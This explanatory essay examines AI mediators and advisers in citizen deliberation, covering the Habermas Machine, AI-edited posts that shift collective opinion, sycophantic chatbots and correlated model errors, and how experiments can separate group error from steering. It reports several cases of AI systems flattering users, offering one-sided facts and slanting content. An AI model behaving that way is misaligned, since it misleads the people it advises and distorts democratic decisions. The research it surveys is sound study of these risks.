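The Habermas Machine takes a more active part than a facilitator, because it writes the position that members vote on. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five. Members do not talk to one another. Each privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the machine then works in steps:

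1. A language model drafts many candidate statements of the group's common ground.
2. A second model predicts, from each member's written opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
3. The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots in an election and picks the winners.
4. Members rank the statements they are shown and write criticisms of the one that comes first.
5. The machine uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and members vote again.

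To compare the machine with people, the researchers made one member of each of 75 six-person groups a mediator, with training and a bonus for statements the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine would do better than a professional mediator.

Members' own positions also converged. The researchers measured agreement as the share of members on one side minus the share on the other, so a split of four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. The change may come from mediation in general, because members also converged when a human mediator's statement beat the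 machine's.

Some of this movement resembles group polarization, an error blamed on unassisted groups. Although the AI was managing the discussions, members on average moved further towards the position that most of their group already held. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

The similar shifts across groups, mentioned earlier, came from an online assembly of 200 people. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The finding that slanted statements did not predict these shifts does not rule out steering. The estimated effect was in the direction of steering, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The test also compared groups whose statements leaned more with groups whose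 statements leaned less, so it could miss a slant that affected every group equally, which is possible because all the groups used the same machine.

### Extra weight for the minority

The machine's first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, matching the minority's average share of the group. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36. Suppose that 71 people rate a proposal 8 out of 10 and 29 rate it 2. The average rating is 6.26, but giving the minority a weight of 0.36 would lower it to 5.84.

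If those ratings are the members' full-consideration views, the first statement was right and the revision is about 0.4 points too low. But the revision is still much closer to the members' views than the 8 that a body would report if its 29 dissenters gave in to the majority. Giving the critics extra weight could also be fully justified if they had raised good arguments that the majority had not considered.

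The majority did not seem to feel cheated. Members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. Even if everyone in the minority preferred it, about half of the majority must have preferred it too. In a further experiment, groups ranked revisions that used their criticisms above revisions that ignored them, so people were not simply favouring the latest statement.

The extra weight probably arose because people who dislike a statement have more to criticise, in which case it came from the members, through a procedure that treats everyone alike. Designers can also add such a weight deliberately. Tessler and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that changing how the system counts the predicted votes could amplify the minority. That could be a defensible rule if the members know about it and accept it. Otherwise, they will take the statement as a report of where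 the group stands, and the added emphasis will influence them without giving them a reason. This would be steering even if the designers meant only to protect dissenters.

Some critics object to the goal of consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, did not think discussion should be structured to end in consensus. The practical worry is that the machine selects statements by predicted approval. A statement can win approval because its argument is sound or because it is vague enough for each side to read in its own way.

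### Small edits that add up

An AI can also change what members say to one another. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on disputed topics while preserving the writer's meaning. Models from different companies shifted the posts in largely similar directions, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

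Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled what happens when people keep reading edited posts. Each person's opinion is a weighted average of the opinion they started with and the opinions they see from others. The AI moves every message slightly towards a fixed point, as if everybody had the same extra neighbour who never changed their mind. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the final shift in average opinion is

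(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × the average change from one edit

where λ is the weight people put on their starting opinion and m is the share of a message's original position that survives editing.

Suppose a body starts at an average of 5 out of 10 and the AI moves each message a tenth of the way towards 8 (m = 0.9). A single edit changes the average message by 0.3 points.

| Weight on one's starting opinion | Multiplier | Final shift in average opinion |
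|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.27 points |
| 30% | 1.9 | 0.57 points |
| 10% | 4.7 | 1.42 points |

The shift grows because people absorb the AI's slant, write their next message from the new position, and have the AI edit that message too. Stubborn people reduce the effect. In simulations on real social networks, with 60% of people using the AI, the shift was up to 8.9 times the average change from one edit.

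These are long-run figures. In the bottom row of the table, the body would have moved only about 0.67 points after three exchanges, so a short assembly would see less than half of the long-run effect. The simulated people also never suspect that the messages lean one way, but real writers may not notice the slant either, since people in Huq and colleagues' experiment sent nearly all the AI's suggestions unchanged.

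A platform's instructions to its AI can create a slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the social network X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the model Grok adds context to a post. They used X's published instructions and 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and another model classified the 1,170 claims Grok produced. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims supported the post and only 4% opposed it.

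The researchers then removed the four instructions one at a time. When they removed the one asking for truthful insights that challenged "mainstream narratives", the difference between the two kinds of post was no longer statistically significant. An organiser who gives an adviser a similar instruction, perhaps hoping to make it more independent, could bias a whole assembly.

### Advisers that agree too much

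Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or other harm. A sycophantic adviser could recreate the conditions of a like-minded group for each member separately.

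*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their views, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the third experiment, in which some chatbots gave facts and others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main cause of the more extreme views, and validation made the conversations enjoyable.

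One-sided facts can mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose that six towns have closed a street to cars, and traffic fell in three and rose in three. Mary and John each start out 50% sure that the same plan would work in their town, and each result should shift their odds by a factor of 2, up or down. If they heard about all six towns, they should stay at 50%. But Mary likes the plan, and her adviser tells her only about the three successes, which takes her to 8 to 1, or 89%. John dislikes it, hears only about the three failures, and ends at 11%. Everything they heard was true, but they wrongly assumed that the adviser chose the towns without regard to what they wanted to hear.

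Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a general version of this result. Someone who receives evidence chosen to fit their current guess becomes surer of it but gets no closer to the truth. They also tested this by asking 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. When the chatbot showed number sets picked at random from those that fit the rule, 29.5% of people found it, compared with 5.9% when they used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1.

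*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a larger test that complicates this picture. It gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money and how much to give a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, and then some talked to an AI. The AI was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet it pulled the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the reverse.

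A version told to be more agreeable had a weaker moderating effect, so sycophancy did matter. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the conversations outweighed the sycophancy, and people did become more accurate on questions with correct answers. They also report that chatbots without special instructions did not change political attitudes in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. An ordinary adviser may therefore be less likely to polarize a body than its flattery suggests, and one that organisers have told to be supportive is a greater risk. Nobody in these experiments went on to deliberate with others. If five like-minded members each brought different one-sided facts from a chatbot, they could push one another further, as the five speakers did in the earlier example.

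### One adviser for 25 people

If all the members of a group consult the same adviser, its advice can pull their choices together and lead them all to make the same mistake.

The 25 people judging the bridge are each right 70% of the time. If they judge independently and vote, the majority is wrong 1.7% of the time. Now suppose an AI adviser is right 90% of the time, and some members adopt its answer while the rest rely on their own judgment.

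| Members who follow the adviser | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7% |
| 5 | 2.4% |
| 8 | 6.1% |
| 12 | 9.9% |
| All 25 | 10% |

Following the adviser makes each follower more likely to be right but the body less likely to be, because the followers' errors no longer cancel out. Twelve followers in a body of 25 nearly decide the result, since all 13 other members would have to be right to outvote them when the adviser is wrong.

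The comparison depends on how accurate the members are without help. If each were right only 55% of the time, an independent vote would be wrong about 31% of the time, and following the adviser would cut that to 10%. An adviser that was right 99% of the time would also beat the independent vote of the original 25. The group loses most when its members stop using useful knowledge they have. The loss is smaller if the AI explains itself, because a member who has seen cracks in the bridge can then notice that the explanation doesn't mention them.

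This error is harder to notice than a cascade. Separate AI-free bodies can fall into different cascades, so some will probably disagree. Ten bodies that follow the same adviser will make the same mistake, so their agreement is little more evidence than one body's opinion. Using a different company's model for each body would help less than one might hope, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar biases across models.

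### Steering and good reasons

An adviser can change people's minds without steering them. If it tells the body about all six towns and explains how they differ from this one, members may change their views a great deal, and that is what advice is for. This kind of persuasion depends on the evidence, because the adviser could not have used the same complete and fair account to support whichever answer it liked.

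The other influences in this section would work about as well for the opposite answer. An AI can restate a low figure or a high one, praise supporters or opponents, and pick three successes or three failures. The success of such an influence is therefore no evidence for either answer. Even true and relevant facts can mislead when someone has selected them to fit a conclusion.

Many real cases are mixed. An AI might describe one family affected by the traffic, which is relevant but also more moving than a table of figures. It helps to ask whether members would still be persuaded if they knew how the adviser had chosen what to show them. Mary would lose most of her confidence if she learned that the adviser had left out the failures. A member who learned that a summary listed the arguments alphabetically would have no reason to change her mind, even though the order may have influenced her.

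Final answers rarely show which kind of influence produced them, since a good argument and slanted drafts could have shifted opinion on prisons by the same amount. Conlon and Schwardmann could measure accuracy on questions with correct answers, but they note that they could not directly measure the quality of decisions that depend on a person's own preferences. Most questions for a public body depend at least partly on such preferences.

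Asking members whether their adviser is biased is not a reliable test, because people judge an adviser partly by whether it agrees with them. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. Members of an assisted body who were surveyed could therefore rate an adviser that flattered them as unbiased and one that told them what they had missed as biased.

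## How can unassisted error and steering be told apart?

Members cannot reliably judge whether their adviser has steered them, so organisers have to give groups different kinds of help and compare where the groups finish. Two bodies are too few for this. In the first section's example, the AI-free body finished at 7.5 out of 10 and the AI-assisted body at 6.2, but people may also have run one discussion better than the other. Organisers can separate this effect from the AI's by running four kinds of group, or arms.

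### Four arms instead of two

The numbers in this example are invented. Many groups in each arm discuss the same proposal, and each arm adds something to the one above it.

| Arm | What it adds | Average final rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | Nothing: no AI, moderator or special rules | 7.5 | |
| Good rules | Mixed tables, trained moderators, a balanced briefing and sealed opening judgments, still without AI | 6.7 | −0.8 |
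| Process-only AI | An AI that summarises and prompts quiet members but has no information about the proposal | 6.6 | −0.1 |
| Full adviser | An AI that also answers questions and offers arguments about the proposal | 6.2 | −0.4 |

Better rules account for 0.8 points of the 1.3-point gap between ordinary discussion and the full adviser. AI management accounts for 0.1, and what the adviser says about the proposal accounts for the remaining 0.4. The AI cannot have caused the 0.8, because no group used one in either the ordinary discussion or the better-rules arm. An organiser who ran only ordinary discussion and the full adviser might have blamed the AI for the whole 1.3. The experiments by Alsobay and colleagues and Li and colleagues also compared several kinds of help, but neither included a full adviser.

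Calling the 0.8 the unassisted error assumes that the rules moved groups towards the full-consideration position R, but the four arms do not show where R is. The Finnish experiments with moderators make the assumption reasonable, but a slanted briefing could also have moved every group in the lower three arms.

The split can also depend on the order in which organisers add the good rules and the adviser. Suppose they run another arm, in which groups get the full adviser but none of the good rules, and these groups finish at 6.4.

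| | No AI | Full adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Good rules | 6.7 | 6.2 |

If the rules are counted first, they account for 0.8 of the 1.3 gap and the AI for 0.5. If the AI is counted first, it accounts for 1.1 and the rules for 0.2. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the AI and the rules partly do the same job, such as getting somebody to voice the missing objections, and whichever is counted first is credited with that shared effect. Averaging the two orders gives 0.5 for the rules and 0.8 for the AI, but the average is only a convention for sharing credit, so it is better to report both orders.

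The adviser lowers the rating by 1.1 in a badly run discussion and by 0.5 in a well-run one. The 0.6 difference is the part of its effect most likely to correct an unassisted error, since groups with good rules made the same move without AI.

### Dividing the adviser's share

The last 0.4 appears only when the AI can discuss the proposal, so it may be steering, information or a mixture. To find out, organisers can collect the adviser's arguments, have people remove the false ones and rewrite the rest in plain prose, and give the result to new AI-free groups that follow the good rules. If these groups finish at 6.4, which is 0.3 below the groups that had good rules alone, three-quarters of the adviser's effect comes from its arguments, whoever delivers them. If they finish at 6.7, the effect depends on something else about the adviser, such as its warmth, its timing or which members it spoke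 to.

Reading is generally less persuasive than talking, so the missing 0.1 is not necessarily steering. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared 200-word messages by two language models with conversations in which the same models argued for the same kinds of political position. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with one model and 52% more with the other, so the messages had about 71% and 66% of its effect. If that held for groups, an adviser whose whole 0.4 came from good arguments would move them only about 0.26 to 0.28 in writing. The groups at 6.4 moved slightly more than that.

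Conversation may be more persuasive because people can ask about what puzzles them, which would be a good reason. It may also persuade through the amount of text it delivers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people try to change strangers' minds about British policy in text conversations. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

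The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 kinds of persuader, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. People could barely tell when a persuader had made things up.

People need to check the adviser's arguments before AI-free groups see them. Otherwise the groups may move because they received many claims, some of them false, and organisers would record the movement as the effect of information. Checking can also mislead organisers. If editors cut 37 claims to 12 for readability, the groups will probably move less, and organisers may mistake the difference for steering. Editors should therefore cut only what is false or irrelevant and record how much they removed. Organisers can also add groups whose adviser writes at human length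 and speed. If the adviser's effect falls from 0.4 to 0.1 in those groups, most of it depended on volume, either because more claims gave the groups more good reasons or only because they gave a stronger impression that one side has a lot to say.

A person could also present the checked arguments aloud. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which human persuaders did worst when they argued for false claims that they disbelieved. A human presenter may therefore act as a second filter, although a presenter who wrongly doubts a true claim will weaken that one as well. In the same experiment, a helpful track record made an AI more persuasive but did not help human persuaders. An AI adviser that has given good answers about bus timetables all weekend may therefore have extra influence when the body turns to its main question. Some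 of this deference is sensible, because past accuracy is evidence of reliability, but being right about timetables is weak evidence of good judgment about values.

Organisers also need to test the adviser they will actually use, with the same instructions, because an adviser can have almost no effect on giving or a large one depending on its instructions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to divide a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first talked to ChatGPT-5.5, some to another person and some to nobody, and neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. But when Hackenburg and colleagues instructed an AI to raise money for Save the Children, people donated about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than they did with professional fundraisers.

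### Advisers built on different models

Another way to divide the 0.4 is to give different groups advisers that run on different companies' models but follow the same instructions. Suppose the groups' average final positions are 5.9, 6.2 and 6.5, depending on the model, and there are enough groups to rule out chance. At most one of these averages can match the full-consideration position, so at least two of the advisers left their groups short of it or took them past it. Parisi and colleagues found a real difference between models in the charity experiment, where one of the three they compared raised an animal-welfare charity's share.

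If all three sets of groups finish at 6.2 instead, the agreement is worth much less than it seems, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. On average, the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.77. The usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. The average of k equally reliable advisers whose errors have correlation r is about as good as the average of

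k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. With three advisers and r = 0.77, this comes to 1.2, so consulting all three adds little to consulting one.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among more than 350 language models, two that both got a multiple-choice question wrong often chose the same wrong answer. On one set of questions this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) suggests that counting companies or model families may overstate how varied a set of models is. Before choosing models, organisers could compare their answers on questions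 like the one the body will discuss, and pick those that disagree most.

### Signs of error and how they can mislead

Experiments with several arms are expensive, so organisers will often have to rely on observing a few bodies. Each of the usual signs has a possible innocent explanation, and some errors leave no sign.

| Sign | What it may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI-free bodies that start on opposite sides move further apart | Group polarization | Each may have pooled its own evidence correctly. If all bodies start on the same side, they can all polarize without moving apart. |
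| Replicate bodies scatter | Cascades, or facts that only some bodies heard | The members of different bodies may want different things. |
| A secret ballot differs from the public vote | Pressure to conform | Members of an informational cascade believe what they say, so their two votes will match. |
| Nobody voiced certain relevant facts | A hidden profile | Members may have known the facts and thought them unimportant. |
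| Assisted bodies finish where their adviser leans | Steering | The adviser may lean towards the right answer. |
| Assisted bodies converge | Steering by a shared adviser | Good evidence also brings bodies together. |

The movement of bodies from different starting points is most useful when organisers have more than one adviser to compare. In another invented example, some bodies start at 4 and others at 6, and they finish as follows:

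| Start | AI-free | Adviser X | Adviser Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

The AI-free bodies begin two points apart and finish four points apart, as they would if each had polarized. When both bodies use the same adviser, whether X or Y, they finish only 0.4 apart. But bodies with adviser X finish one point above bodies with adviser Y wherever they start, so the result depends on the choice of adviser as well as on the evidence about the proposal. An organiser who had used only adviser X might miss this and conclude that AI had corrected the polarization and brought everybody to the truth.

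Scatter is common even in carefully run bodies. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two five-day citizens' juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each with 18 people and the same facilitators, expert witnesses and materials. In four scenarios, jurors voted anonymously for one of three systems: one that explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert, one that was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation, and a more accurate one that gave none. The juries voted similarly on three scenarios. On the fourth, about software that screens job applicants, Manchester's jurors cast six votes for each system, while 14 of Coventry's chose the one that gave a partial explanation.

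Dealing these 36 votes at random into two juries would produce a difference this large in support for the middle system slightly less than 2% of the time. With four scenarios, the chance of at least one such difference is about 7%. Chance in who sat on which jury could therefore explain the difference, though the discussions may have added to it, since jurors who talk do not vote independently. If Coventry had also had an AI adviser, its organisers could easily have credited the AI with the difference.

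*Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully, Bozentko and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar pair. Two juries of 17 people from Greater Manchester heard the same witnesses over three days. One was more willing to share patient records for public benefit, and the other wanted patients to have more control. The juries gave very similar reasons, so they probably weighed the same considerations differently, and a hidden profile is a less likely explanation.

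Organisers can investigate scatter further by reconvening the same people. *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021) describes doing this online, with participants' pseudonyms changed so that they would not realise they had deliberated together before. According to an account on the legal site JD Supra, the study had 1,403 participants, and groups were generally consistent when they judged similar cases. If so, differences between bodies may come more from who is in them than from chance events in a single discussion. But a group can also repeat its errors, because the same talkative person may open the discussion both times and start the same cascade.

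Checking for unvoiced facts is laborious. Córdova and colleagues had people read all 3,655 messages in their hiring experiment and record which fact about which candidate each one mentioned. Even accurate counts can mislead. Groups whose members received private AI messages voiced hardly any more private facts than unaided groups did, but for a given amount of discussion they repeated widely known facts about half as often, which could be mistaken for better sharing. On a public question, someone must also list the facts that should have come up. It is safer to compile that list from AI-free replicates and outside experts, because a list drawn from the assisted bodies would make the AI-free body seem to have missed whatever the AI adviser emphasised.

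Organisers can measure where an adviser leans by asking it the question many times, in different words, before any body meets. It is harder to tell why a body finishes near the adviser's answers. Spiro faced the same problem with forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events. For 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Spiro compared how far the crowd's forecast moved with how far it was from the language models' forecast. The crowd tended to move towards the models (a correlation of 0.20), but both the crowd and the models were also moving towards what eventually happened. When Spiro took the actual outcome into account, the models' separate pull was too small to distinguish from zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a pull of the size it estimated, so a modest influence remains possible.

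This analysis needs a known outcome, which a question such as euthanasia does not have. Organisers can get part of the benefit by adding side questions whose answers they can check, including some that the adviser gets wrong. If the AI-free bodies mostly answer those correctly and the assisted bodies repeat the adviser's mistakes, the assisted members are deferring when they should not, and may be doing so on the main question too. This evidence about the main question is weaker if they treat the adviser as an authority on facts but not on values.

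Agreement among assisted bodies is the most ambiguous sign. Li and colleagues found that the distance between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank by 0.56 points during discussion when members had first reflected with an AI, and by 0.37 when they had first watched a video. Either better preparation or a subtle push in one direction could explain the larger drop. Whether agreement is suspicious also depends on how much of it to expect. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about whether language models agree "too much" can change drastically with the assumed difficulty of the questions and the choice of models to compare. Organisers need not worry if ten assisted bodies all oppose a plainly dangerous bridge, but they should look more closely if all ten favour the same tax rate, since informed people usually differ on tax rates.

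Organisers may not be able to tell good influence from steering by waiting to see which views members drop, because members may forget a view they held for good reasons and keep one that an adviser steered them into. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the people had.

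### How many groups it takes

Even a perfect set of arms needs enough groups to distinguish a real difference from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two arms, at the usual 5% threshold for significance, organisers need

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

groups in each arm, where s is the standard deviation of final averages among groups in the same arm. Suppose that s is 1.0, so that about two-thirds of groups finish within a point of their arm's average.

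| Difference in the example | Size | Groups needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion and full adviser | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Ordinary discussion and good rules | 0.8 | about 25 |
| Process-only AI and full adviser | 0.4 | about 98 |
| Good rules and process-only AI | 0.1 | about 1,570 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of groups needed. The overall gap is fairly easy to detect, but detecting the part that might be steering takes ten times as many groups, and dividing that part further would take more still. With 98 groups of 25, each arm would need 2,450 people. If each were paid £525, as jurors were in the Manchester and Coventry juries, payments alone would cost about £1.3 million per arm, or £5.1 million for all four.

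Comparing a single pair of assemblies settles very little. If the adviser had no effect and s were 1.0, the two bodies would still finish at least 1.3 points apart about 36% of the time. If the adviser instead lowered ratings by 0.4, the assisted body would still finish above the other about 39% of the time.

Making the groups larger helps only a little. In the earlier example, individual views had a standard deviation of 2.5, so random selection alone gives the averages of 25-member groups a standard deviation of 0.5. The rest of the variation between groups must come from the discussion. Doubling the membership to 50 reduces only the variation from random selection, and organisers would still need about 86 groups, or 4,300 people. With groups of ten they would need about 135 groups but only 1,350 people, if discussion adds no more variation in small groups than in large ones. Using many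 small groups therefore takes fewer participants to measure an adviser's influence than using fewer large ones, although a ten-person online discussion may not reproduce what happens over several weekends.

Organisers can also test each group in more than one condition and compare it with itself, as Parisi and colleagues did in the charity experiment. If a group's results in two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, detecting the 0.4 difference takes 49 groups that try both conditions, instead of 196 that try one each. But a group can't deliberate afresh on a question it has just settled, so this works only with several comparable questions. People also drop out. The researchers' formula calls for 264 groups to detect a small difference in agreement. They recruited enough people for 265, and 225 groups finished.

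### Blaming the control group

A serious objection to looking for errors in the AI-free body is that someone who trusts the AI can then dismiss any unwelcome dissent by saying that the dissenters had polarized, missed facts or followed a loud first speaker. This is always possible, because no real discussion is perfect. Suppose organisers look for five signs of error, and each appears independently by chance in 20% of healthy bodies. Then 67% of healthy bodies will show at least one sign (1 − 0.8⁵). If an AI-free body's findings counted only when it showed no sign of error, they would rarely count, and the body would stop being a check on the AI.

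The best answer is to measure errors before anyone knows about the gap. Organisers can do this in four steps:

1. Before the first meeting, they publish the signs they will look for, how they will measure each one, and how much each finding will reduce the weight of a body's answer.
2. Members record their final ratings, and the organisers seal them.
3. A separate team checks every body, assisted and unassisted, by the same standard and publishes its findings.
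4. Only then does anyone open the ratings.

The team will not be completely blind, since a transcript usually reveals where the discussion is heading. Removing the AI's messages and the closing statements would help, as would having different people check different parts so that nobody sees a whole discussion. As a related precaution, the people who designed and ran the Manchester and Coventry juries took no part in collecting or interpreting the evidence on jurors' reasoning.

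Organisers should also test a diagnosis of error. If an AI-free body reached 7.5 because its members had polarized, new AI-free groups under better rules should finish lower. In the four-arm example they did, but they only came down to 6.7, still 0.5 points from the assisted groups. The organisers can no longer dismiss that remaining gap by blaming the original discussion.

Deciding in advance what would count as steering also protects the assisted body, because critics cannot then change the standard after seeing the conclusion. Without a fixed standard, a critic of AI can call any conclusion steered and cite some summary in the transcript that put one side's arguments first.

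### When there is no gap

Organisers may also be wrongly reassured when the two bodies agree, because equal errors leave no gap between them. Suppose that R is 6.0 for both bodies. The AI-free body polarizes and finishes at 7.0. The adviser stops the assisted body from polarizing but leans towards the proposal, so that body also finishes at 7.0. Both answers are one point too high, but the gap is zero.

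The two middle arms would expose this, because groups with good rules and groups with a process-only AI would both finish at 6.0, while ordinary discussion and the full adviser would both give 7.0. The agreement between the outer arms would then look like a coincidence that needs explaining. Organisers who run all four arms only after finding a gap would never see it, because the outer arms show no gap.

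Comparing arms cannot reveal an error that everybody shares. Members of every arm may arrive with the same mistaken belief, and the AI may have learned it too. Spiro found some evidence of this in the forecasting data. Before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters were too optimistic or too pessimistic on much the same subjects as language models later were, with a correlation of 0.87. This is only suggestive, because it rests on five subject areas. But language models learn from what people write, so they could easily pick up people's mistakes. An AI-free body and an AI-assisted one would then agree on the wrong answer, however well the organisers ran them.
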